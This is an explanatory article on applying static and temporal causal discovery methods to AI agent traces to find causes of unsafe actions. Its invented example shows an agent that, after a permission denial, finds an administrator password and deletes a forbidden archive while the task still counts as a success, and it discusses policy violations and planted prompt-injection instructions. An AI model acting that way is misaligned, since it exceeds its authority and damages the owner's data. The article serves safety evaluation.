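# Static and Temporal Causal Discovery from the Action Records of AI Agents

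## Agent traces and causal graphs

Causal discovery is the inference of cause and effect from data. It usually produces a causal graph, in which arrows connect variables that are direct causes to the variables they affect. Researchers use causal discovery in medicine and Earth science, and some now apply it to the records of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The aim is to learn why an agent took an unsafe action, meaning one that causes or risks harm, or that the agent had no authority to take. The static approach reduces each run of the agent to one row of a table and compares many rows. The temporal approach keeps the order of the steps, the delays between them, or their clock times.

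### How an agent produces a trace

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the language model assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the final message. Each prompt contains the whole previous prompt, so the model has the full history at every decision. The only exception is when the history exceeds a set length and Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute.

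One run on one task, from first input to final outcome, is an episode. The recorded sequence of its inputs, reasoning, actions and tool results is a trace, and each entry, usually an action together with its result, is a step. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes a trace as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the tool's result, and y is a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. The state sₖ (s₀ at the start) is everything the model decides from at step k: its instructions, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The model draws aₖ at random from a distribution π(· | sₖ), so the same state can yield a different action on a second try.

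In an invented example, a company asks an agent to get a nightly report running again on a server whose disk is full. The agent is allowed to delete only temporary files.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what fills the disk | Checks disk usage | 98% full, mostly an archive of old reports |
| 2 | Clear the temporary files | Tries to delete them | Permission denied |
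| 3 | Look for another way | Searches the server's settings files | One file contains an administrator password |
| 4 | The archive is old and large | Deletes the archive, using the password | 40 gigabytes free |
| 5 | There is space now | Runs the report | Report complete |

The unsafe action is step 4, where the agent used a password nobody had given it and destroyed records it had no permission to touch. The report still ran, so a test that checks only for a finished report would count the episode as a success.

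Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this happens often. They cite an analysis by Levy and colleagues of web agents working under a policy document, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved policy violations. In their own study of a simulated airline help desk, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal success scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when users pressed for something the policy forbade. They also warn that evaluators can report how often a behaviour occurs with an outcome, but should avoid causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. Causal discovery tries to draw causal conclusions from recorded data by relying on a set of assumptions.

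### One trace in three data forms

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can export the same logs as a table with one row per sample (roughly, an episode), one row per message or one row per event (UK AISI, *Log Dataframes*). The invented trace can take three similar forms. The first is a row of a static table, which has one row per episode and doesn't record when things happened within an episode.

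| Episode | Denied | Searched | Archive deleted | Steps | Report ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 5 | yes |

Nobody can tell from this row whether the agent searched the settings files because of the denial, or met the denial in the course of a search already under way. A sequence of steps preserves that information:

| Variable | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
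|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied (D) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Searched (S) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive deleted (U) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence also gives the lag, the number of steps between a cause and its effect. If the denial caused the search, the lag is one. The sequence doesn't include how long anything took, so the analyst needs a list of timestamped events for that.

| Start | End | Event |
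|---|---|---|
| 09:00:03 | 09:00:04 | Disk check |
| 09:00:09 | 09:00:09 | Deletion of temporary files, denied |
| 09:00:15 | 09:00:52 | Search of settings files |
| 09:01:40 | 09:02:05 | Deletion of the archive |
| 09:02:11 | 09:06:30 | Report run |

Most gaps between events last five or six seconds, but the gap before the archive was deleted lasts 48 seconds. The cause could be a long stretch of reasoning or a slow connection. The event format in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* has fields for the start and completion of each model call and for the number of retries, which help distinguish these explanations.

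All three forms depend on coding free text into variables, and some of the resulting columns are more reliable than others. "Permission denied" is a standard error message, so a simple text search will catch it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) reports that searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many cases of agents refusing a task, because models phrase refusals in so many ways. Language models can do the coding instead, but they also make errors. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for faulty test tasks, it found 23 of the 25 that human reviewers had identified but also flagged 12 sound ones. Such errors carry over into any graph that an analyst builds from the columns.

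### Causal graphs and conditional independence

The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X. Most methods require an acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other, and conditionally independent given a third if this holds once the third is known. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains how the graph relates to the data. Given its parents, each variable is independent of every variable that is not downstream of it. The joint probability of all the variables is therefore the product of one factor, P(X | parents of X), for each variable X.

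Suppose a static table covers many episodes like the invented one, and that archives disappear more often in episodes with a denial. Suppose also that this association vanishes when the analyst looks only at agents that searched, or only at agents that did not. D and U are then independent given S. A chain, D → S → U, would produce the pattern: the denial sets off a search, and the search turns up a password. But so would a fork, D ← S → U, in which an agent that searches widely runs into locked folders and also runs into passwords. The two graphs factorise like this:

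- chain: P(D) · P(S | D) · P(U | S)
- fork: P(S) · P(D | S) · P(U | S)

The first two factors multiply to P(D, S) in both lines, so any distribution that fits the chain also fits the fork, and collecting more episodes does not help distinguish them. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent, and no test of those independences can distinguish them. The difference matters to the company because repairing the file permissions would prevent deletions if the chain is right but would have no effect if the fork is right.

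In a collider, two variables cause a third, as in S → U ← W, where W is the presence of a readable password somewhere on the server. Suppose that S and W each occur in half of all episodes, independently, and that the agent deletes the archive exactly when both occur. The episodes without a deletion are then of three equally likely kinds: a search without a password, a password without a search, and neither. A password is present in a third of these episodes, but in none of those where the agent searched. S and W are therefore independent over all episodes but dependent once U is known. A chain or a fork gives the reverse pattern, so an analyst who sees this one can orient both arrows from the table alone.

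Verma and Pearl published the general rule in 1990, as did Frydenberg. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Deciding Markov Equivalence of Directed Cyclic Graphical Models* (2013) restates the rule that two acyclic graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent exactly when they have arrows between the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them.

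### Observation, intervention and hidden common causes

An intervention sets a variable from outside rather than observing its value. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) explain the standard notation in *One Thing Leads to Another*. The operation do(X = x) fixes X at x and deletes every arrow into X, because X no longer depends on its former causes. In general, P(Y | do(X = x)) differs from P(Y | X = x).

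Two recorded variables can be correlated without either affecting the other if an unrecorded factor, called a hidden common cause, influences both. Suppose half the servers are badly configured, with wrong permissions and exposed passwords. On these, agents encounter a denial in 80% of episodes and delete the archive in 40%. On the well-configured half, the figures are 20% and 10%. Denials do not affect whether an agent deletes the archive. Four in five episodes with a denial come from badly configured servers, so the deletion rate in episodes with a denial is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. In episodes without one, it is 16%. An analyst with no data on server configuration would therefore see deletions more than twice as often after a denial. But if an evaluator forced a denial in every episode, or prevented all denials, the deletion rate would be 25% in both cases.

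Medicine has long had this problem. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a doctor who prefers to give one of two treatments to sicker patients, which makes a direct comparison of the results misleading. An analyst who has recorded the common cause can compare cases where it is the same: within each kind of server, the deletion rate is the same with and without a denial. Averin and colleagues show that if the common cause is not recorded, a discovery algorithm that assumes there are no hidden common causes will join the two variables. Other algorithms can mark such a connection as unresolved.

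### Graphs over time

For a sequence of steps, the graph can have a separate node for each variable at each step. This is the unrolled graph (Butler and colleagues call it the full graph). Suppose that a denial at one step makes a search more likely at the next, that searching leads to further denials, and that a search makes deletion more likely one step later. For steps 2 to 4 the arrows are as follows, with the summary graph, which has only one node per variable, underneath:

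```
Unrolled graph:   D2 → S3 → D4
                  S2 → D3 → S4
                  S2 → U3
                  S3 → U4

Summary graph:    D ⇄ S → U
```

The summary graph contains a loop between D and S, but the unrolled graph has no loops because every arrow points forward in time. If the same arrows recur at every step, a short section of the unrolled graph represents the whole graph. Butler and colleagues use such a "window graph" by default.

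The summary graph is easier to read, and according to *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023), most work in the field aims to produce one. That survey also warns that summary graphs do not always support predictions about interventions. The loop above shows why they might not. In the unrolled graph, blocking S3 removes its influence on U4 and leaves the influence of S2 on U3 in place. The summary graph has only one S, so it cannot show when the search is blocked.

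### Causes in general and the cause of one episode

People who ask why agents take unsafe actions may want to know what tends to cause them across many episodes, or what caused this one. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples of both general and specific causal claims. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is about a type of event, while "The drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine. Courts also separate the two kinds of claim. Dawid and Musio describe a case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to establish both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court left the general claim open only for the highest dose, and held that the specific claim could not be established in the two test cases.

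A causal graph learned from many episodes describes general effects, but it usually gives only a range for the probability that one event caused another in a particular episode. Dawid and Musio show how to calculate that range. Suppose an evaluator inserts denials at random, and agents delete the archive in 30% of the episodes with a denial and 10% of those without, a risk ratio of 3. For one episode with both a denial and a deletion, the probability that the deletion would not have happened without the denial is at least 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and could be as high as 1. Running more episodes does not narrow this range, because the same episode can't be observed both with and without the denial. Replay, which restores an agent at a recorded step and runs it forward again, comes closer to that comparison than is possible in most fields.

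The bound also fails if there is a hidden common cause. On the mixed servers the risk ratio was 34/16, or about 2.1, so the formula would put the probability that the denial was the cause at 53% or more, even though the denials had no effect.

Even a perfect comparison with and without the suspected cause can mislead. Suppose a second settings file had held the same password. If the first file had been missing, the agent would have found the second and deleted the archive anyway. The first file therefore fails the "but for this, no harm" test, even though the agent got the password from it. Philosophers call this preemption, and nearly all of them count the first file as a cause.

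The choice of which step to test also matters. Shah describes a support agent that receives a customer message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. Shah considers it a mistake to blame the tool call, because it only carries out the decision made in the previous step. Similarly, step 4 of the archive trace did the damage but may not be where the episode went wrong.

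## Learning causes from one row per episode

A static table is suited to studying what makes unsafe actions more common in general, but it cannot show at which step the archive episode went wrong. Its columns can hold the starting conditions, the agent's actions and the outcome. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), for example, reduces each trace of a programming agent to its number of steps, the amount of text the model processed and whether the agent produced a valid fix.

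### Independent episodes and random assignment

Most discovery algorithms assume that the rows are independent draws from one distribution. Steps within an episode violate this assumption because every prompt contains the whole history. Separate episodes come much closer to satisfying it, provided that each starts from a fresh copy of the environment. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) relies on this separation between episodes in a study of 7,003 traces, in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. In 515 of the model-and-task pairs, the model succeeded on some tries and failed on others. The model's ability and the task's difficulty are constant within a pair, so they can't explain those differences.

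The analyst also doesn't have to choose a lag. One agent may act on a planted instruction two steps after reading it, and another twenty steps after. A method that looks back five steps misses the link in the slower agent, but the static table has the same entries for both.

Discarding the order of actions sometimes loses very little information. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, and measured how closely each run's own set of tools matched the list. Successful runs matched it better than failed runs of the same model on the same task, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Measures that included order gave similar but weaker results. Lee also found that a call to a tool outside the list made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which a static table would not show. The gap between successful and failed runs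 became clear only about three quarters of the way through, so part of it may be an effect of failure, since an agent already in trouble may well start trying unusual tools.

The best argument for the static table is random assignment. If an evaluator flips a coin before each episode to decide whether a condition applies, nothing about the episode can influence the coin. The difference in average outcomes then estimates the effect of the condition without any information about timing.

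Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, studied agents that write lessons for themselves after each task and read them in later prompts. They grouped the lessons into eight blocks and flipped a coin in every practice episode to decide whether to include each block. They prove that the difference in mean success between episodes with and without a block is an unbiased estimate of its effect, averaged over all combinations of the other blocks. They can estimate all eight effects from one batch of episodes, while leaving out one block at a time would take 4.5 times as many episodes for the same precision.

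The agent's own judgement of its lessons was much less reliable. It had tagged a rule to always supply an answer when closing a task as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. Many of the tasks expected no answer, but the agent gave one in 69.0% of those tasks with rules like this in the prompt, compared with 37.5% without them. Selecting lessons by measured effect, and checking the selection on fresh episodes, raised average success to 66.9 out of 100, compared with 55.5 for the full set of lessons and 54.1 for none. Pham and colleagues measured task success, but the design would work equally well with unsafe actions as the outcome.

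*MMLA* (2026), which proposes a design for systems that learn through memory, warns that randomisation does not repair a wrong definition of the outcome, a broken reset or interference between episodes. An agent that carries notes from one episode into the next can have all three problems. An evaluator also cannot assign the agent's later behaviour before the episode begins. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) therefore randomises repeatedly within each trace, but an analyst with only one row per episode needs a discovery algorithm for the columns that nobody randomised.

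### The PC algorithm on a worked example

Suppose an evaluator flips one coin to decide whether a web page contains injected text (I, instructions planted by an attacker) and another to decide whether the prompt includes a policy reminder (R). The agent may then try a workaround (W), such as looking for another way past a denial. It takes an unsafe action (U) with probability 0.5 after a workaround and 0.02 otherwise. The rate of unsafe actions in each condition is therefore 0.5 × P(W) + 0.02 × (1 − P(W)).

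| Injected text | Reminder | Workaround | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 60% | 30.8% |
| yes | yes | 20% | 11.6% |
| no | no | 10% | 6.8% |
| no | yes | 5% | 4.4% |

The reminder lowers the rate by 19.2 points when there is injected text and by 2.4 points when there is none, or 10.8 points on average. These effects can be measured without a causal graph, but a graph can show whether the reminder works by preventing workarounds or in some other way.

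The PC algorithm is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016) describes its three stages. The algorithm first finds which variables are directly connected, then finds the colliders, and then orients any other connections whose direction follows from those colliders. With enough episodes, it works on the example as follows.

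1. PC draws a line between every pair of variables, which makes six lines.
2. It tests each pair for independence and deletes the line if the test finds no association. I and R came from separate coins, so their line goes. The other five stay. Unsafe actions, for instance, occur in 21.2% of episodes with injected text and 5.6% of those without.
3. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding one other variable fixed. Among episodes with a workaround, the unsafe rate is 50% whatever I and R are, and among the rest it is 2%. The lines I – U and R – U go. The lines I – W, R – W and W – U survive this round and the next, which holds two variables fixed.
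4. It looks for colliders. I and R both have a line to W but none to each other, and they were independent without any knowledge of W. Only a collider produces that pattern, so the arrows are I → W ← R.
5. It orients the last line. An arrow from U to W would make W a collider between I and U, and those two would then have been independent at step 2. They were not, so the arrow is W → U.

```
I → W ← R
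    ↓
    U
```

PC oriented every arrow correctly without using timestamps or the fact that the evaluator randomised I and R. The reminder works by preventing workarounds.

The result depends on PC's assumptions that the graph is acyclic and that there are no hidden common causes. The data in this example can partly check the second assumption. Suppose half the episodes had a carelessly written prompt that encouraged both workarounds and unsafe actions, and no column recorded it. If a workaround occurred without injected text, the careless prompt would be more likely to be present, and so would an unsafe action. I and U would therefore remain associated among the episodes with a workaround, and PC would keep the line between them. The absence of that line is evidence against a hidden common cause of W and U.

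PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose the table showed that the reminder on its own led to workarounds in 50% of episodes instead of 5%, perhaps because it mentions a trick the agent would not have thought of. Workarounds would then occur in 35% of episodes both with and without a reminder. PC would delete the line R – W in the first round of tests, although the reminder raises the workaround rate by 40 points under some conditions and lowers it by 40 points under others. Without that line there is no collider either, so the lines I – W – U would stay unoriented.

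The amount of data also matters. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) prove in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm* that PC converges on the right answer as data accumulate, even with very many variables, if each has few direct connections and the data are Gaussian. Variables with many connections make PC slower and less accurate, according to *The Reduced PC-Algorithm* (2018), and an unsafe action with a dozen contributing causes would be such a variable. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) notes that finite samples can also produce contradictory colliders. Rare outcomes make these problems worse. In 400 episodes of the example, only about 16 would have both a reminder and an unsafe action, and real agents may be unsafe far less often than this one.

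PC treats a failure to find an association as an independence, so it tends to miss true arrows when it has too little data. The *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) found this when it let PC and two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose a limited number of interventions on systems with known graphs. PC proposed too few arrows, while the language models proposed too many. PC scored highest, with 42.7% on a measure that combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found.

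### Searching for the graph with the best score

A score-based method compares whole graphs. One common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is

BIC = log L − (k/2) · log n

where L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the graph, k is the number of probabilities the graph has to estimate, and n is the number of episodes. The second term penalises complexity.

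The true graph in the example needs eight probabilities: one each for I and R, four for W and two for U. Adding an arrow I → U raises the total to ten, because U then needs a probability for every combination of W and I. With 400 episodes, this increases the penalty by log 400, or about 6. The fit improves by only about 1, by chance, so the search rejects the arrow. Removing the true arrow I → W would lower the penalty by the same amount but worsen the fit by about 35.

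Four variables allow 543 acyclic graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Finding the best one is NP-hard in general (*DAGs with No Fears*, 2020), so most methods search greedily. Greedy equivalence search (GES), for example, adds arrows until no addition improves the score, then removes arrows until no removal does.

Scoring avoids PC's long series of yes-or-no tests, in which one early mistake can cause errors in later steps. It still needs independent rows and a suitable model for the probabilities, and in its usual form it assumes no hidden common causes. It also can't distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs, because BIC gives them the same score.

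### NOTEARS and LiNGAM

*DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018) replaced the search through separate graphs with a continuous optimisation problem. Its method, NOTEARS, puts the strength of every possible arrow between d variables into a d × d matrix B. It models each variable as a weighted sum of the others plus noise, and looks for the weights with the smallest squared error, usually with an added penalty on large weights to keep the graph sparse. The weights must also satisfy

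h(B) = tr(e^(B∘B)) − d = 0

Here B∘B is B with every entry squared, so positive and negative weights can't cancel. For any matrix M, e^M is the sum 1 + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, where 1 is the identity matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) explains that the kth power of B∘B has a nonzero diagonal entry exactly when some route of k arrows returns to where it started. The identity matrix contributes d, which the formula subtracts, and the remainder is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. For two variables with arrows of strength a and b in opposite directions, h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero.

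The algorithm raises the penalty for loops each round until h is almost zero, then deletes weak arrows. Because h is smooth, ordinary optimisation software can search for the graph, but it may find only a local optimum.

Without the sparsity penalty, the squared error for two correlated variables is smaller when the arrow runs from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. This direction is correct if the noise has the same variance in both variables. Otherwise the direction depends on the units, and an arrow between the number of steps and the running time can reverse when the analyst switches from seconds to hours. Rescaling both variables to equal variance removes this artefact, but both directions then have the same error.

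LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, can break such ties. It also treats each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, but it requires the noise terms to be independent, continuous and non-Gaussian. Suppose X and a noise term e each take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + e. Predicting Y from X leaves the error e, which is independent of X. In the other direction, the best linear prediction of X is Y/2. If Y is 2, X must be 1 and the error is zero, but if Y is 0, the error can be anything from −1 to 1. The size of the error therefore depends on Y, which rules out Y as the cause. If X and e were both Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, so this comparison could not identify the cause.

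With more variables, LiNGAM recovers the noise terms using independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals into independent sources, and then infers the arrows from those terms. It can orient graphs that PC and BIC cannot, and its variables can even be timestamps.

Neither linear method suits the worked example, because all four variables are yes-or-no and the effect of the reminder depends on whether there is injected text. The reminder lowers workarounds by 40 points with injected text but by 5 points without it, and a weighted sum cannot express that difference. PC can handle both the yes-or-no variables and this interaction if it uses a test for categorical data. The linear methods are better suited to numeric columns such as running time or length of reasoning.

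### Loops, equivalent graphs and the choice of columns

All of these methods return graphs without loops, so they can show a loop, such as the one between denials and searches, as at most one arrow.

Equivalent graphs are also a problem. If the experiment omits the reminder, PC finds only the undirected edges I – W – U, which fit a chain in either direction or a fork from W. The evaluator knows that nothing influenced the coin for I, so the first arrow must be I → W, and W → U follows. Records from agents in ordinary use come without that knowledge. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, warn that people easily read too much into such partly oriented graphs. They also want analysts to show every decision to drop, rescale or recode a variable, since each can change the graph.

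A redundant column can make PC miss causes. Suppose the analyst codes workarounds twice, once with a text search and once with a language model, and the two columns always agree. Each copy is then independent of everything else in the table when the other is held fixed, so PC deletes every line except the one between the two copies. The resulting graph shows no causes for unsafe actions, although they are 25 times as likely after a workaround.

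A missing column can hide a confounder. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that task difficulty confounds the relation between a trace's length and its success, so an analysis that omits difficulty may wrongly attribute failure to episode length. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) includes matched traces with the same visible content but different causes of failure, which no algorithm can tell apart without more recorded data.

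*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) shows that a learned graph can be badly misleading if nobody inspects it. The paper studies planners that predict the consequences of an action before taking it, in simulated systems with known causes. An earlier version reported that a model with a learned causal graph broke safety limits 36 times less often (0.5% against 18.0%) than a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi reran the code and found that the graph had been empty in every run. The data are sequences with a lag of one step, and the study doesn't involve language models, but an analyst could make the same mistake with a static table.

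The earlier version evaluated the graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of arrows that must be added, removed or reversed to reach the true graph. The distance was 8 in the main ten-variable system, which the paper presented as evidence of precise learning. But the true graph had eight arrows, so an empty graph would also score 8. (In the I-R-W-U example, an empty graph would score 3.) The learned graph was in fact empty, because every possible arrow started exactly at the threshold for inclusion and the penalties for complexity and loops pushed them all below it. The loop penalty, which came from NOTEARS, was unnecessary because all the arrows ran forward in time and so couldn't form loops.

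The safety result came from the test's design. Every action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so predicting the outcome required no graph. The unsafe values also lay outside the models' training range. When Madapathi moved them inside it, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%, and Madapathi withdrew the 36-fold claim.

The new experiments are more favourable to causal structure, but only when the model uses the observed variables. They score planners on a scale from 0, for one that knows the true system, to 1, for one that assumes actions do nothing, so lower is better. With the observed variables, the model recovered the graph exactly in all 15 runs with ten variables. It scored 0.25 against 0.31 for the best alternative, a difference within the noise, and 0.18 against 0.28 on combinations of actions absent from training. When the same model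 had to construct its own variables, it scored 0.68, the worst score of all. An intervention on a constructed variable did not correspond to the intended change in the real one. For a table of agent episodes, this favours columns for things an evaluator can change, such as a reminder or a file permission, over abstract scores for "caution" or "confusion".

### Static discovery on agent records

Very little direct evidence exists on how these methods perform with language-model agents. No published study appears to have run PC, a score-based search, NOTEARS or LiNGAM on a table with one row per episode. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes causal research that reconstructs dependencies from the content of the logs instead. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) contrasts its method, which learns from sequences of actions, with PC and NOTEARS, which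 assume independent samples.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is probably the nearest case. It runs conditional independence tests on features of the steps in a failed trace, and ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. The method found the decisive step in up to 36.2% of cases, on benchmarks where the paper reports under 20% for the best earlier methods. But the analysis works within a trace and uses time, so the argument from independent episodes does not apply to it. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns graphs from recorded episodes of simpler agents trained on games and control tasks. It cautions that the graphs describe the agents' behaviour and not their internal reasoning, and the same would be true of a graph learned from any table of agent episodes.

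LiNGAM has done well in safety tests of self-driving cars. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested Baidu's Apollo software in a simulator in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They divided the area around the car into 32 zones and recorded, moment by moment, which zones contained another vehicle, what the car did and whether there was a collision. LiNGAM estimated a causal graph from each drive. Their software then mainly changed the vehicles with the largest estimated effects, and favoured drives whose graphs contained something new. It found an average of 98.4 violations in ten-hour runs, against 42.4 for the best of three other methods. When the changes were chosen at random, it found 52.6.

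The graphs evidently helped identify vehicles worth changing, but there is reason to doubt the individual arrows. LiNGAM assumes continuous noise, while the variables here are yes-or-no. The rows are also far from independent, because they are successive moments of one drive.

For language-model agents, the closest method in practical use is corpus-level statistics, which compares features of whole traces without drawing a graph. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Scale AI. Some of its agents read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses, and others test each hypothesis by computing a feature for every trace and comparing it across outcomes. In one example, the agent had used Python for 112 of its wrong answers, and in 94 of those (84%) the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. This is useful, but it is closer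 to a description of the failure than to a cause, and the figure does not include how often correct answers had the same flaw.

The reports seem to help people repair agents. Six engineers who received a report raised a spreadsheet agent's success rate from 27.0% to an average of 57.4%, while six who received one from the strongest competing system reached 43.2%. On a harder set of professional tasks, the gain was only about one percentage point.

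Manglik and colleagues also tried something closer to a classical static analysis, with significance tests on 40 to 60 hand-made features per benchmark. This and three other statistical baselines lost all 48 comparisons with Insights Generator. These comparisons are limited evidence about accuracy, because the judges were language models comparing written reports, and they usually preferred a report that still contained its unsupported findings to the same report without them. In a more informative experiment, a programming agent used Insights Generator's reports to improve a second agent, which then solved 34 of 144 tasks. When Manglik and colleagues removed the component that uses a language model to code each trace into features, the number dropped to 19, below the roughly 31 that the agent solved with no changes. Removing any other component they tested changed the number by at most four.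 Each version had only one trial, but the result suggests that an analyst who wants to learn causes from a static table should work on the features before the algorithm.

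## Learning causes from order and delay

The order of steps can settle the direction of some arrows that a static table leaves open. A cause can't come after its effect, so if searches become more common in the step after a denial, the arrow between them must run from the denial to the search. In the static table, the chain D → S → U and the fork D ← S → U were Markov equivalent. Numbered steps make it possible to distinguish them, because under the chain a denial raises the chance of a search at the next step, while under the fork a search raises the chance of a denial at the next step. If both happen, the analyst can keep both arrows, because the unrolled graph has no loop.

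A sequence can also contain a relation that the static table loses. Suppose that each tool result has a 50% chance of containing a planted instruction (X), regardless of earlier events. The agent takes an unauthorised action (A) at the next step with probability 0.5 if there was a planted instruction, and 0.1 if there was not. In an episode of 20 steps, the chance of no planted instruction is about one in a million, and the chance of no unauthorised action is about one in a thousand. A static table with a yes-or-no column for each would therefore have "yes" in nearly every cell. Columns with counts would do better, since episodes with more planted instructions tend to have more unauthorised actions, but the counts would not show which came first. Both the effect and its direction are easy to find in the sequence.

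### Granger causality and transfer entropy

The economist Clive Granger proposed the oldest formal version of this idea in 1969. X Granger-causes A if past values of X improve the prediction of A beyond what A's own past already provides. In the linear version, the analyst fits

Aₜ = c + a₁Aₜ₋₁ + … + a_K Aₜ₋K + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + b_K Xₜ₋K + eₜ

where K is the longest lag considered and eₜ is noise. X Granger-causes A if any of the b coefficients differs from zero. In the example, K = 1 is enough, and the fit gives c = 0.1, a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 0.4. A regression of X on the past of both variables gives zero for every coefficient except the constant.

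Transfer entropy applies the same idea without assuming a linear relation. It relies on entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. An event with probability p has entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The transfer entropy from X to A is the reduction in uncertainty about the next A that comes from knowing X, when A's own past is already known:

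T(X → A) = H(Aₜ₊₁ | Aₜ) − H(Aₜ₊₁ | Aₜ, Xₜ)

This is the simplest form, which uses one step of history. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that it equals a conditional mutual information, I(Aₜ₊₁ ; Xₜ | Aₜ). Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

In the example, unauthorised actions occur at 30% of steps, and one such action says nothing about the next. The calculation is:

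- without X: H(0.3) = 0.881 bits
- with X: ½ × H(0.5) + ½ × H(0.1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.469 = 0.734 bits
- T(X → A) = 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147 bits

In the other direction, the next X is a fair coin flip whatever the agent did, so its entropy is 1 bit whether or not we condition on A, and T(A → X) is zero.

Including the target's own past changed nothing here, but it matters when the target's value persists. Suppose X keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Planted text is then present in the step after 71% of unauthorised actions but only 41% of other actions, and the delayed mutual information from A to X is about 0.06 bits. The agent still has no effect on the text. The association arises because an earlier planted instruction prompted the action and then persisted. Once the analyst accounts for the current value of X, A adds nothing to the prediction of the next value,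 so the transfer entropy is still zero. Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* introduced transfer entropy to solve this problem, because delayed mutual information can't distinguish an exchange of information from a shared history.

One step of history may not be enough. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) recommends conditioning on as much of the target's past as possible, since otherwise the target's own memory can look like outside influence. Shared causes can also be misleading. If a file the agent reads at step 1 prompts a search at step 2 and a deletion at step 3, the search will predict the deletion without causing it. Conditional transfer entropy deals with this by also conditioning on the file, if it was recorded.

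The size of a transfer entropy is harder to interpret than whether it is nonzero. Suppose an agent has two modes and switches whenever it meets a planted instruction, which again appears at half of all steps. Neither the instruction nor the current mode alone helps predict the next mode, but together they determine it exactly. The transfer entropy from the instruction to the mode is therefore one bit, although the instruction alone provides none of that information. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues on similar grounds that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information. This objection matters little when deciding whether to draw an arrow, since planting an instruction does change the agent's next mode, but it matters more when adding up transfer entropies to rank the causes.

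### PCMCI

Granger's approach tests each possible cause while holding all the others fixed. Ten variables with lags of up to five steps make 50 possible causes, so each test has to condition on 49 others. If every variable is yes-or-no, those 49 have more than 500 trillion combinations, too many for any collection of traces to cover.

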